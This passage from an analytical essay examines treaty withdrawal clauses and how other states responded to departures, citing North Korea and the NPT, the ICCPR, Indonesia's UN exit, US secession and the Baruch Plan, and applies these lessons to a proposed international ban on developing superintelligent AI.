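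Norway also borders Russia and belongs to NATO, but it stayed in the convention, so the threat did not make withdrawal inevitable. However, mines are a fairly minor weapon, and Norway could give them up without risking its survival. A government that believed its neighbour was close to superintelligence would find it much harder to conclude that it could safely give up advanced AI.

If a departing member is engaged in an armed conflict when its six months end, the convention also delays its withdrawal until the conflict is over. Drafters of humanitarian treaties use such rules because a ban on a weapon does little good if it lapses when fighting starts. Ukraine's president signed a decree on withdrawal on 29 June 2025, but Ukraine could not lawfully leave while Russia was attacking it, so in July it told the United Nations that it was suspending the convention instead. Several members objected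 that the convention does not allow suspension.

An AI ban could contain a similar rule that delayed any exit during a crisis, but Ukraine's response suggests that a state in serious danger would stop complying anyway. Under that rule, Ukraine remained a member on paper but stopped observing the ban, so what would have been a lawful departure became a dispute about breach.

### The threat to leave as a check on the enforcing authority

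Threatening to leave can also protect members from an authority that exceeds its powers. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that dissatisfied members of an organisation can either leave or complain, and that complaints carry more weight when leaving is possible. In 1975 the United States gave notice that it would leave the International Labour Organization, which it considered too politicised. It left and stopped funding the organisation in 1977, then returned in 1980 after the organisation had changed its conduct.

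States can also use withdrawal to limit a body that reinterprets what they agreed to. In the late 1990s, three Caribbean states left human rights treaties or withdrew from the jurisdiction of the bodies that applied them. Helfer recounts that those bodies had interpreted the treaties in ways that in practice abolished the death penalty in the three countries. Whether the states were resisting overreach or escaping a legitimate ruling depends on one's view of the ruling, but a right to withdraw permits both.

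A similar dispute could easily arise under an AI ban whose rules can tighten without most members having a vote, as in the MIRI draft. Suppose the authority extended inspections from large clusters to university laboratories, and some members thought the danger did not justify this. If they could leave, the authority would have to consider whether the extra safety was worth losing them, which would give it more reason to listen to their objections than if they had to stay.

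The threat of withdrawal would protect some countries more than others. Helfer expects powerful states to gain more than weak ones from threatening to leave, although weak states can improve their position by acting together. The United States and China could make the most persuasive threats, but they would need the protection least because they would lead the ban. If a small country without a chip industry left, its departure would matter little to the other members, and it would lose its supervised access to computing power. The Netherlands and South Korea would have more leverage because a ban would depend on their control over chipmaking machines and memory.

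Threats to withdraw do not always work, even when strong states make them. According to *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, many regional powers that left an organisation hoping to reform it or find something better came back with little changed.

A member that leaves an organisation in protest usually withdraws its money and its vote, but if it left an AI ban, inspectors would also no longer be able to monitor its chips. The authority could not easily tell whether the member had left because inspectors were abusing their powers or because it wanted to train a forbidden model, and a cautious authority would prepare for the second possibility. If members expected that response, few would risk leaving over an ordinary grievance, so the threat of withdrawal would become a weaker check on the authority where it was most willing to use force.

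### Whether states that cannot leave will cheat

Finke claims that states are more likely to violate a treaty that leaves them too little sovereignty. This is partly because he expects governments to revise their views of AI's risks and benefits faster than their views on most subjects, so they would want a plausible way out. He also assumes that members cannot shut down one another's chips, which leaves damage to a state's reputation as the main reason to comply. Under those conditions, he thinks, even a small loss of sovereignty would be enough to make a state break the rules.

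Finke offers no data for this claim. Helfer similarly expects very strict exit rules to lead to widespread violations if compliance becomes unexpectedly burdensome. Ukraine's suspension of the landmine convention fits that prediction, because compliance became much more burdensome and Ukraine could not lawfully leave. But this is a single case, and a country under invasion might have ignored the ban whatever the withdrawal terms were.

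A right to withdraw does not stop a state from cheating when it gains more by cheating secretly than by acting lawfully. The Biological Weapons Convention allows members to withdraw on three months' notice, but the Soviet Union stayed in and secretly violated it, which let it keep benefiting from other states' restraint.

The five states that left the landmine convention had little use for secrecy, because they wanted to deter an invasion and mines deter only an enemy who knows about them. A government racing towards superintelligence would probably want secrecy, because its rivals might respond to an announcement by starting their own projects or by attacking. It would have a reason to leave openly mainly if inspectors were likely to catch it anyway. An exit clause would therefore reduce cheating more in a ban with good inspections than in one without them.

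A withdrawal clause would also do more to encourage honesty in a ban that left departing states alone. Under such a ban, a state that gives notice is free to do what the treaty forbids once the notice period is over. The MIRI draft withholds that freedom, so a state would gain little by giving notice and would show the other members when to start watching it more closely. The more willing the members are to use force against any state that leaves and builds, the less reason a determined state has to leave before it starts building.

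## Article X of the nuclear treaty and North Korea's withdrawal

North Korea is the only state to have left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). It began forbidden nuclear work while still a member and left only after inspectors had caught it. The case is the closest precedent for a state leaving an AI ban to build what the ban forbids, though the exit clause was only one cause of the outcome and probably not the main one.

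### What Article X requires

Article X(1) of the NPT is a supreme-interests clause. A state may withdraw without anyone's approval if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, provided that the events relate to the subject of the treaty, which is the spread of nuclear weapons. It must give all the other parties and the United Nations Security Council three months' notice, and the notice must state what the events are.

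Most of the wording of the withdrawal clause comes from the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. As Bunn and Timerbaev recount in *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (2005), Britain and the United States first proposed a list of acceptable reasons for leaving that treaty, such as a violation by another party or a test by an outside state. Their draft also let a state considering withdrawal ask for a conference of all the parties to assess the situation. The American negotiators needed a right to withdraw to win over senators, who expected China to test a bomb soon. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, held that any state could drop obligations that had come to threaten its supreme interests, and he wanted no wording that hinted at China. The negotiators compromised on "extraordinary events" and dropped the conference.

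When American and Soviet negotiators adapted the clause for the NPT, they added the statement of reasons and the notice to the Security Council. Brazil's delegate objected that the Council existed to keep the peace and should have no role in how states leave a treaty. The American delegate answered that a withdrawal might endanger peace, so the Council ought to discuss it. The three months' notice gives Council members time to find out what the state is planning, bargain with it and agree on a response while the state is still bound by the treaty.

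### Whether a state needs good reasons

Bunn and Timerbaev, who helped negotiate the NPT for the United States and the Soviet Union respectively, conclude that the right to withdraw is conditional. They argue that the drafters would not have required a state to give the Security Council its reasons unless someone was meant to judge them. In their view, a state that cites ordinary events, or events unrelated to nuclear weapons, has not met the treaty's standard, and the Council may delay or prevent its withdrawal.

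In *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?*, the law professor Joyner (2012) argues that only the departing state decides whether events justify its withdrawal. The clause applies "if it decides" that the events have occurred, and the notice need only list the events that the state "regards" as having jeopardised its interests. Joyner accepts only one limit, which is that the state must act in good faith and may not invent a pretext. Other governments can criticise its reasons but cannot overrule them. He points to the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, under an almost identical clause. President Bush cited a general change in the world since 1972 rather than a particular event, and Russia did not dispute the United States' right to leave. In 2007, the United States conceded that the NPT gives nobody the power to stop a withdrawal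 whose stated reasons are frivolous.

Joyner has the better reading of the text. The negotiators of 1963 had a draft that provided for a conference to assess a state's reasons, and they left that provision out. But Bunn and Timerbaev are right that the Security Council can act, because its authority comes from the United Nations Charter, not from Article X. Under Chapter VII of the Charter, the Council can give binding orders to any state once it finds a threat to the peace. It could therefore order a state that had lawfully left the NPT to keep following the treaty's rules. Such an order needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States.

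### The first threat to leave

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, after the Soviet Union made membership a condition of supplying two reactors. By then, according to the International Peace Institute's *North Korea and the NPT*, it had its own uranium, trained engineers and a small reactor of its own design at Yongbyon. The treaty obliged it to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. North Korea put off the agreement needed for these inspections until 1992.

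The inspectors started work that May and soon found that North Korea had probably separated more plutonium, which can fuel a bomb, than it had declared. They asked to take samples at two waste sites, and North Korea refused. Early in 1993, the IAEA demanded a "special inspection", the first time it had used that power. In March, North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the treaty, citing an American and South Korean military exercise and the inspectors' alleged bias.

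Withdrawal would also have ended the inspections. Kirgis (2003) points out in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* that North Korea's agreement with the IAEA was to last only as long as it belonged to the NPT. The drafters had thus given a state under suspicion a lawful way to end inspections.

The IAEA reported the case to the Security Council. According to Bunn and Rhinelander's *NPT Withdrawal*, most of the Council's members seemed ready to demand that North Korea stay in the treaty, but China objected. The Council only called on North Korea to admit the inspectors, and North Korea again refused. The United States meanwhile opened direct talks with North Korea, which suspended its withdrawal in June 1993, one day before it was due to take effect.

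The dispute over access continued, and in May 1994 North Korea began unloading spent fuel from its reactor without inspectors present. The inspectors needed to observe the unloading to work out how much plutonium North Korea had made in the past. The United States seriously considered military action. Former president Jimmy Carter helped calm the crisis in June, and in October the United States and North Korea concluded the Agreed Framework.

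North Korea promised to freeze and eventually dismantle its plutonium programme under IAEA supervision, and to stay in the NPT. The United States promised two power reactors of a type less suited to making bomb material, heavy fuel oil until the reactors were ready, steps towards normal relations, and assurances that it would not threaten or use nuclear weapons against North Korea. North Korea had broken the treaty and threatened to leave it, yet it obtained far more than most members ever got for complying. In return, it stopped making plutonium for eight years. Inspectors confirmed the freeze but never established what North Korea had done before 1992.

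### The one-day notice

In October 2002, American officials told North Korea that they had evidence of a secret programme to enrich uranium, the other route to a bomb. North Korea at first seemed to confirm the programme and later denied it. The United States and its partners suspended the oil shipments. In December, North Korea broke the IAEA's seals, interfered with its cameras and ordered the inspectors out. On 10 January 2003, it announced that its withdrawal from the NPT would take effect the next day.

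North Korea argued that it needed to give only one more day's notice in 2003 because it had served all but one day of the required three months in 1993. Article X does not mention suspending a notice or reviving it ten years later. Bunn and Timerbaev also find the argument inconsistent. In 2003, North Korea complained that President Bush had placed it in an "axis of evil" and was planning a pre-emptive attack. If those were its reasons, it was giving a new notice and had to wait another three months. If it was relying on the old notice, it had to justify leaving in 2003 by a military exercise held in 1993.

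This objection could delay the withdrawal by only three months. Du Preez and Potter (2003), in *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT*, wrote that most observers expected the withdrawal to take effect on 10 April, three months after the announcement. Kirgis was not sure of even that delay. He read the notice requirement as a promise, which meant that a state that broke it might owe compensation but would still have left the treaty.

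The Security Council therefore still had its three months. On 12 February, the IAEA's board voted 31 to 0, with Russia and Cuba abstaining, to refer the case to the Council. Disarmament Diplomacy's *No Breakthrough in North Korean Nuclear Crisis* (2003) records that the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the board North Korea had been in "chronic non-compliance" since 1993. A week later, the Council passed the matter to a group of experts. On 8 April, China blocked even a statement of criticism. The Council met behind closed doors on 9 April, and its president told reporters that members were concerned.

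China and Russia were only part of the reason the Security Council did not act. The United States had put the subject on the agenda but did not press for action. It was fighting a war in Iraq, and North Korea had said it would treat sanctions as a declaration of war. The notice period gave the Council the time the drafters had intended, but the permanent members did not agree on how to use it.

North Korea told the other parties in January 2003 that it had no intention of making nuclear weapons. In February 2005, it announced that it had them. That September, in talks with China, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States, it promised to give them up and return to the NPT. The deal soon broke down over when North Korea would get a power reactor and over American action against a bank that held its money. In October 2006, North Korea carried out its first nuclear test.

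Within a week, the Security Council adopted Resolution 1718 under Chapter VII, with China and Russia voting in favour. The Council imposed sanctions, demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal, and ordered it to abandon its weapons and comply with the obligations of NPT members. The order was an exception to the general rule that a treaty creates no duties for states outside it. North Korea ignored the order and tested again in 2009. By 2017, the Council had tightened the sanctions several times and North Korea had intercontinental missiles.

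### A disputed membership

More than twenty years later, the NPT's members still have not agreed whether North Korea left. United Nations documents continued to list it as a party whose status was uncertain, and at the 2005 review conference the chair kept its nameplate but did not display it. The International Peace Institute gives several reasons for the ambiguity. Leaving the question open would make it easier for North Korea to return and would give other states no official precedent to cite. It also lets members avoid choosing between doing nothing and punishing a state for using a right that the treaty gave it.

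During the 2026 review conference in New York, dozens of states again issued a joint statement of concern. The Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* reports that other members do not regard the withdrawal as legally valid, although members who ask North Korea to return seem to assume that it has left. On 6 May, North Korea's ambassador to the United Nations, Kim Song, said that the treaty did not bind his country under any circumstances. He called attempts to impose the treaty's obligations a "wanton violation" of international law, according to Bernama's *N. Korea Not Bound by NPT Under Any Circumstances* (2026).

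Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea wanted the conference to call on North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons. *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) reports that Russia objected that "this issue is closed" and that Iran supported Russia. The final draft did not mention North Korea's weapons. The conference then failed to adopt any document, chiefly because the United States and Iran could not agree on a sentence about Iran. Russia had voted for Resolution 1718 twenty years earlier, so time and changing alliances have helped North Korea's position more than its legal arguments have.

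### What the exit clause caused

If the NPT had contained no right to withdraw, North Korea would probably have built the bomb at about the same time, but as a member in breach of the treaty. It would still have had its uranium, its reactor and whatever plutonium it had already separated, and China could still have blocked action by the Security Council. North Korea had already broken its inspection agreement by 1993, and it expelled the inspectors in December 2002, while it was indisputably still a member.

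The clause did help North Korea in smaller ways. It set a deadline in 1993 that hurried the United States into talks, and it provided a legal argument for ending inspections. The suspended notice also let North Korea claim for years that it had a "unique status" under the treaty, a position ElBaradei called legally untenable. But the notice was already suspended when the two countries negotiated the Agreed Framework. By then, the United States was mainly worried about the fuel rods, which North Korea could have unloaded without ever threatening to leave the treaty.

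Ahlström, in *Withdrawal from arms control treaties*, compares North Korea's withdrawal with the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The United States left because the missile defences it planned would have violated the treaty, while North Korea left after violating the NPT. He found that the duty to give reasons restrained neither government and that neither suffered for leaving. He wrote before the Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea in Resolution 1718, but those sanctions were a response to a nuclear test, more than three years after the withdrawal.

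Peh and Park (2026) argue in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* that the treaty did what it was designed to do. The NPT and the IAEA are meant to expose violations so that governments can respond, and have no power to punish states themselves. Inspectors found North Korea's false declaration within a year of starting work. This is a fair defence of the inspectors, but exposure is valuable only if somebody acts on it in time. Governments had thirteen years between the first findings and the first nuclear test. Under an AI ban, they might have much less time. The MIRI draft sets its ceiling at 10^24 operations, which 100,000 H100 chips running at full speed could perform in about three hours, although nobody knows how much more computing superintelligence would take.

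### Whether the treaty delayed the bomb

North Korea tested its first bomb almost 21 years after it joined the NPT, but the treaty probably delayed the bomb by less than that. Experts disagree about when North Korea decided to build a weapon; some date the decision to the 1970s and others much later. North Korea may also have had enough plutonium for one or two bombs by the early 1990s. The best-documented delay is the eight-year freeze under the Agreed Framework, which also halted work on two much larger reactors. The freeze came from a separate bargain with the United States, but the treaty had brought in the inspectors whose findings led to that bargain.

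A harsher view is that the NPT restrained only states that did not much want the bomb. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea cheated and left. Peh and Park describe a similar common verdict, that the treaty succeeded overall but failed against determined states. South Korea and Taiwan are partial counterexamples, since both wanted nuclear weapons but gave up their efforts to get them. But du Preez and Potter attribute this to American pressure in the 1980s. The United States could press them hard because they depended on it for protection.

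How much a state wants the bomb also depends on what its neighbours do. A government that trusts them not to acquire nuclear weapons has less reason to seek its own, so the treaty may have kept some states from ever becoming determined to get the bomb. An AI ban could likewise ease each state's fear of its rivals, but it would have less effect on a government that wanted superintelligence for its own sake.

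### How often states leave

The NPT took effect in 1970 with fewer than 50 members. It had 188 by 2003 and has 191 today, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). If membership rose steadily until 2003, members have spent a combined total of roughly 8,400 years in the treaty. One withdrawal in that time is a rate of about 0.012% per member per year.

At this rate, there would be only a 3.5% chance that any of the ten capable states imagined earlier would leave an AI ban within 30 years. But that figure rests on a single withdrawal. If the true rate were four times as high, there would still be about a one in eleven chance of seeing no more than one withdrawal by now, and the 30-year risk would be about 13%.

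A more serious problem, as with the Biological Weapons Convention, is that most of the 8,400 years belong to states that were never likely to build the banned weapon. Many lacked the industry, others relied on American protection, and the five recognised nuclear powers were allowed to keep their weapons. Iraq, Libya, Iran and North Korea are a closer comparison, because all four did secret weapons work while members of the NPT, for very roughly 75 years in total. Only North Korea withdrew, which gives a rate of 1.3% a year, close to the 1.7% for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Washington Naval Treaty. At that rate, the chance that at least one of ten states would leave within 30 years is about 98%.

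This second figure is too pessimistic for most bans, because it counts only states that had already decided to cheat. Japan and Germany could have built nuclear weapons long ago, but they have stayed in the treaty and haven't tried to build them. The right rate for an AI ban lies between the two figures and depends on how many capable states come to want superintelligence. Three of the four cheats broke the rules without leaving the treaty, so a withdrawal rate also leaves out most of the cheating.

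### Attempts to tighten Article X

North Korea's exit prompted many proposals for making withdrawal harder. Most came before or at the 2005 review conference, which ended without substantive agreement. The proposals have since made little progress. Ford, in *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal*, counts only one result, the Security Council's 2009 Resolution 1887, which he describes as non-binding.

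ElBaradei wanted the Security Council to review every notice of withdrawal automatically, and a panel of senior statesmen appointed by the UN secretary-general wanted immediate inspections as well. In Resolution 1887, the Council promised to address any notice without delay. This commits it to hold a discussion, as it did in 2003. No state has given notice since the resolution, so the promise has not been tested.

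France and Japan proposed that a state that leaves the treaty should remain responsible for violations it committed as a member. The UN Security Council affirmed this principle in Resolution 1887. It was the easiest reform to accept because it restated existing law. Nobody had seriously claimed that North Korea's withdrawal excused its earlier breaches, but no one could hold it accountable for them.

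Germany suggested a much bigger change, under which a state in breach of the treaty could not withdraw at all. This would have legally kept North Korea in the NPT, but the treaty's members have never adopted it. The former IAEA official Pierre Goldschmidt later proposed an approach that did not require amending the treaty. The Security Council would decide in advance, in a binding resolution, that withdrawal by a state already found in breach was a threat to the peace, so that it could move straight to choosing a response. The Council has not passed such a resolution.

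Several governments wanted departing states to return nuclear equipment acquired as members, or to keep it under inspection permanently. Resolution 1887 encouraged suppliers to write such terms into their contracts. These terms could greatly affect a country that had imported its nuclear industry, but they would have taken little from North Korea. Bunn and Rhinelander note that North Korea copied the Yongbyon reactor from a British design that was already public and probably fuelled it mostly with its own uranium. A similar rule for AI chips might do more, because so few companies can make them, but a departing state would keep what its engineers had learned.

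Ford, a former American official, blames the lack of progress partly on Russia and China, which he thinks tolerate the spread of nuclear weapons when it mainly threatens the United States and its allies. He also says that non-aligned states sincerely object to being locked into an unequal bargain, since they gave up nuclear weapons while five other members kept theirs. Many governments also fear that if they reopened Article X, others would demand other changes and the whole treaty might unravel. Eleven countries raised the subject again in the Vienna Group of Ten's *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024).

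Ford would not rule out withdrawal completely. He imagines Poland, South Korea or Taiwan facing conquest by a nuclear-armed neighbour after American protection had collapsed, and doubts that anyone could fairly tell such a country to give up its existence for the sake of the treaty. A state whose rival was close to superintelligence would make the same argument for leaving an AI ban. Its case would be weaker if superintelligence is as dangerous as supporters of a ban believe, because a second project to build it would not protect anyone from the first and would add another chance of disaster.

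## Treaties and unions without a right to leave

Germany's proposal to stop states in breach of the NPT from withdrawing would have changed little except North Korea's legal status. Premise 4 of the dilemma holds more generally that denying states a right to leave works only if other states back the denial with force. A rule against leaving determines whether a departing state is still bound by its obligations, and it is easy to write. Drafters can create one just by omitting an exit clause, because Article 56 of the Vienna Convention normally bars withdrawal from a treaty without one. Stopping a state that leaves anyway takes money and perhaps soldiers, and states have often adopted such rules without any plan to enforce them.

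### North Korea and the civil rights covenant

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) obliges its members to respect rights such as free speech, fair trial and freedom of movement, and has no withdrawal clause. North Korea joined in 1981. Its second report to the Human Rights Committee, the independent experts who monitor the Covenant, was due in 1987, but the Committee sent 17 reminders and received nothing. On 21 August 1997, a different UN panel passed a resolution, by 13 votes to 9, calling on North Korea to submit the report and let its citizens leave the country. *Democratic People's Republic of Korea and the ICCPR* (Evatt, 1998) recounts that North Korea had warned it would leave the Covenant if the resolution passed. Its notice of withdrawal was dated two days after the vote.

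The United Nations' *Notification de la République populaire démocratique de Corée* (1997) contains the correspondence about North Korea's withdrawal from the Covenant. The country's foreign minister called the withdrawal self-defence, which he said no international rule or procedure could restrict. He complained of an American and South Korean military exercise, as his government had done when it gave notice under the NPT in 1993. He also wrote that North Koreans already had far more freedom than the Covenant required.

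The UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, replied with a legal memorandum that reviewed the possible grounds for leaving. The Covenant's drafters had let states withdraw from an optional procedure for complaints between governments and from a separate protocol on complaints by individuals, so they had considered exit and chosen not to allow it for the Covenant itself. According to the memorandum, human rights treaties also "express universal values from which no retreat should be allowed", and a critical resolution was not a fundamental change of circumstances. North Korea could leave only if every other party agreed, and Helfer notes that Denmark formally refused.

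The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 26 (61)* took a stricter view. It concluded that international law does not permit a member to withdraw from the Covenant, and did not mention Annan's exception for unanimous consent. The Committee reasoned that the Covenant's rights belong to the people living in a country, who keep them whatever their government later does.

There would be more room for dispute over whether states could leave an AI ban with no exit clause. In 1963 Humphrey Waldock, who was preparing the rules that became the Vienna Convention, listed disarmament treaties among those that states could not leave. His colleagues disagreed about the list and never adopted it. Both the memorandum and General Comment 26 also rely on the idea that temporary treaties carry a right to leave. A government that wanted to leave an AI ban could use this argument, because supporters often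 describe the ban as lasting only until researchers can build superintelligence safely.

Once it was clear that North Korea could neither leave the Covenant nor get the resolution annulled, it resumed contact with the Committee in late 1999, according to 38 North's *Scrutinizing North Korea's Record on Civil and Political Rights* (2021). It submitted the overdue report in March 2000 and sent a delegation to Geneva in July 2001. A delegate told the Committee that people could invoke the Covenant directly in North Korean courts, according to the *Summary Record of the 1945th Meeting* (2001). In its *Concluding Observations of the Human Rights Committee, Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2001), the Committee welcomed a cut in the number of capital crimes from 33 to five, but observed that four of the five were essentially political. It also raised concerns about torture, forced labour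 and the permits North Koreans needed to travel within their country.

North Korea's next report was due in January 2004 and was still missing in 2021. The country has never officially revoked its notice of withdrawal, and 38 North concludes that it effectively no longer considers itself a member. The government's treatment of its own people has in many ways become harsher over the past decade. The UN human rights office's *Situation of human rights in the Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2025) describes continued "total control over the population", tighter limits on movement than ten years earlier, at least four political prison camps, and at least six laws since 2015 that widened the use of the death penalty, though former detainees reported slightly less violence from guards.

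North Korea remained legally bound by the Covenant even though no government used or threatened force to keep it in. But the other members had little at stake, since North Korea's violations mainly hurt North Koreans. They would have had a much stronger reason to act if its departure had endangered their own populations, as a departure from an AI ban might.

The missing exit clause did keep one government from leaving. In 1987 the Committee decided that the Covenant's protection against discrimination extended to social security, so the Netherlands would have to change its benefits laws considerably. Evatt reports that the Dutch government considered withdrawing, received legal advice that it could not, and dropped the idea. A permanent AI ban might similarly keep a law-abiding government from leaving when it tired of the restrictions, but it would do less to restrain a government that saw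 withdrawal as self-defence.

Similar treaties that allow withdrawal have lost more members. The three Caribbean states in the death penalty dispute left the protocol on individual complaints but remained in the Covenant. The treaty that created the International Criminal Court lets members leave on one year's notice, and Human Rights Watch's *Sahel Countries’ Withdrawal From ICC Betrays Victims* (2026) records that Niger, Burkina Faso and Mali gave notice in June 2026. Chad, Nauru, Tajikistan and Venezuela have also moved to leave after American pressure, according to The Express Tribune's *Tajikistan becomes fourth country to withdraw from ICC since US diplomatic push* (2026). The exit clause is only part of the explanation, because a court that can imprison a country's leaders gives them a stronger reason to leave than a committee that asks for reports.

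### Indonesia's absence from the United Nations

The United Nations Charter has no withdrawal clause either, which Helfer attributes partly to the many departures from the League of Nations. But at San Francisco in 1945, the founders recorded their understanding that the organisation would not compel a member to stay if exceptional circumstances made it feel it had to leave.

Indonesia left the United Nations in January 1965, although the UN Charter has no provision for withdrawal. It was fighting a small undeclared war against Malaysia, whose existence as a state it opposed, and it left in protest when Malaysia took a seat on the Security Council. Britain objected that the circumstances were not exceptional and that Indonesia was still bound by the Charter's basic rules on peace. The secretary-general, U Thant, said only that he hoped Indonesia would resume cooperation. Nobody tried to stop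 Indonesia from leaving, and officials removed its nameplate.

President Sukarno lost power to General Suharto in 1966. The conflict with Malaysia ended that August, and in September Indonesia announced that it would resume full cooperation with the UN. The president of the General Assembly suggested that Indonesia had only paused its cooperation and had never withdrawn, and no member objected. This fiction made Indonesia's return much easier, because a new applicant would have needed the Security Council's recommendation, which any permanent member could have vetoed. The fiction also avoided setting a clear precedent that states may leave. Helfer describes similar arrangements for Soviet-bloc states that walked out of other UN bodies in the 1950s. They came back as if they had been temporarily absent, and paid part of the dues they had missed.

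This tolerance seems to be general. Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas, political scientists writing for Good Authority in 2026, know of no international organisation that has refused to let a member leave, even where its treaty was silent. They count 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, and find that half of the states that withdraw eventually return. The remaining members can usually wait safely. But Indonesia was away for about twenty months, and under an AI ban that could be long enough for a state with a large stock of chips to develop the banned AI.

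The Security Council could have ordered sanctions or military action against Indonesia whether or not its withdrawal was valid. Article 2(6) of the Charter requires the United Nations to ensure that non-members also follow its principles as far as is necessary for peace.

### The American and European unions

Before the United States used force to keep states in the Union, its government held that secession was illegal but did not stop it. The Constitution does not mention leaving the Union. In December 1860, as South Carolina prepared to secede, President James Buchanan told Congress that no state had a right to do so, but that the federal government had no power to make war on a state to keep it in. Seven states had declared their secession by the time Abraham Lincoln took office the following March.

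Lincoln agreed with Buchanan that secession was unlawful, but he believed a president had to enforce federal law in every state. After Confederate forces attacked Fort Sumter in April 1861, he called for 75,000 militiamen. Four more states then seceded, largely because they would not help fight the first seven. The war killed more than 600,000 soldiers. Similarly, a member of an AI ban that was content to obey the limits might still leave if the other members asked it to join an attack.

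The Supreme Court did not rule on secession until 1869, four years after the North won the Civil War. In *Texas v. White*, Texas sued to recover federal bonds that its Confederate government had sold during the war. It could bring the case directly to the Supreme Court only if it was a state of the Union, so the Court had to decide whether Texas had ever left. Chief Justice Salmon Chase held that it had not. He wrote that the Constitution "looks to an indestructible Union, composed of indestructible States". Texas's act of secession was therefore void, and the buyers had to give up the bonds.

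Chase said a state could still leave through revolution or with the consent of the other states. The second route resembles Annan's answer to North Korea. By including revolution, Chase accepted that a state could leave if it was strong enough. Justice Robert Grier dissented, arguing that Texas was plainly not a state of the Union then, since it was under military rule and had no representatives in Congress. The majority's reasoning had effect in Texas only because the army had already reunited the country.

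The European Union's treaties also had no provision for leaving until 2009, when the Lisbon Treaty added Article 50. Britain still held a referendum in 1975 on whether to stay, and its partners made no plans to keep it in by force if it voted to leave. Under Article 50, a member decides to leave by its own constitutional procedures and then notifies the others. Its membership ends when a withdrawal agreement takes effect or, without one, two years after notice, unless all the members agree to an extension. Britain gave notice in March 2017 and left in January 2020, after three extensions. Britain alone decided to leave, but the other members had considerable influence over the terms because it wanted access to their market.

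A right to leave does not guarantee a peaceful departure. The Soviet constitution gave every republic the right to secede, yet Soviet troops killed more than a dozen civilians in Lithuania in January 1991, ten months after it declared independence. In both the American and Soviet cases, the central government already had an army and officials in the territory that was trying to leave, and a treaty organisation normally has neither. To keep its members from leaving, as Lincoln did, an authority would need forces of its own or members willing to lend theirs, and would then have much of the power of a state.

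### Punishment without a veto in the Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed an international authority whose members could not use a veto to escape its control. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to a new UN commission. The authority would own or control every activity that could lead to a bomb, from uranium mining onward, and would license and inspect all other atomic activities. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

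Baruch listed offences that would deserve punishment, including possessing a bomb or bomb material illegally, interfering with the authority's work, seizing one of its plants, and running a dangerous project without a licence. He wanted the penalties to be as immediate and certain as possible and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto them. He did not specify the penalties, but against a large country they could have meant war.

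Baruch's proposal did not address withdrawal. A state that withdrew to build a bomb would have had to seize the authority's plants or set up unlicensed ones, and he had listed both as violations. An American memorandum that July also suggested that the treaty define "armed attack" to include some preparations for atomic attack, so that other states could respond in self-defence. The MIRI draft uses a similar argument to justify action against countries outside its agreement.

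The Soviet Union rejected the plan and proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, and each government would punish violators under its own laws. Soviet diplomats objected that the United States would keep its bombs while other countries opened themselves to inspection. They also expected the Americans to have a majority in any body without a veto, and did not want foreigners to control part of Soviet industry. The commission endorsed the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union vetoed the plan in the Security Council in 1948 and tested an atomic bomb in August 1949.

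The loss of the veto was one of several objections and may not have been decisive. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb, so he would probably also have refused a version of the plan that kept the veto. Dean Acheson, a senior American diplomat who had overseen the report behind the plan, thought the punishment clause added nothing except a reason for the Soviet Union to refuse. If a great power violated the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, and the voting rules would not make that decision easier.

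The refusal still shows a problem with a ban that members cannot leave. Such a ban can begin only if the states it most needs to restrain consent to it, and a state that wants to keep its options open has good reason to refuse. A state that refuses is legally freer than a member with a right to withdraw, which would at least have to give notice. The United States alone had atomic bombs until 1949, but it did not attack the Soviet programme to prevent this outcome.

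Negotiators of an AI ban would have an advantage over Baruch as long as no country has superintelligence, because no country could ask the others to forgo it while keeping its own. But a country with fewer chips and weaker models might still see a permanent freeze as a way to preserve its rivals' lead, much as Soviet leaders saw the American plan.

### What legal permanence adds

Premise 4 is false if it means that a treaty cannot bar withdrawal unless someone is ready to enforce the bar by force. The Covenant has allowed no withdrawal for half a century, and nobody has had to enforce that with soldiers. It remains true that such a bar will not by itself stop a determined state that already has the means to act alone. That limit is what matters for an AI ban, because one such state might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

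Barring withdrawal still gives a ban's members more economic options against a state that leaves, because it makes leaving a breach. The law of state responsibility lets an injured state take countermeasures, which are acts that would normally violate its own obligations, such as suspending a trade agreement. Members could use them against a state that had left unlawfully, but not against one that had left by an agreed procedure and owed them nothing. Countermeasures may not include force, however. For that, members would need the Security Council's authorisation or a valid claim of self-defence, either of which could apply equally to a country that had never joined, so the bar gives them no additional right to attack.

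Denying states a right to leave could also discourage outsiders from helping a state that leaves anyway. The buyers in *Texas v. White* lost their bonds because they had bought them from a state government whose secession the Court refused to recognise. A chipmaker or bank that did business with a state in breach of an AI ban might worry about similar losses. Courts could impose those losses only if they treated the ban as binding on private companies, so governments would have to write it into domestic law.

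But if leaving were a breach, the other members could suspend the ban under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, whereas a lawful withdrawal would leave them bound unless they withdrew too. The drafters could prevent this, because the same article lets a treaty set its own rules for what happens after a breach. They would then be asking each member to promise to keep observing the ban even while another state developed advanced AI.

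## What draft AI bans do about a state that withdraws

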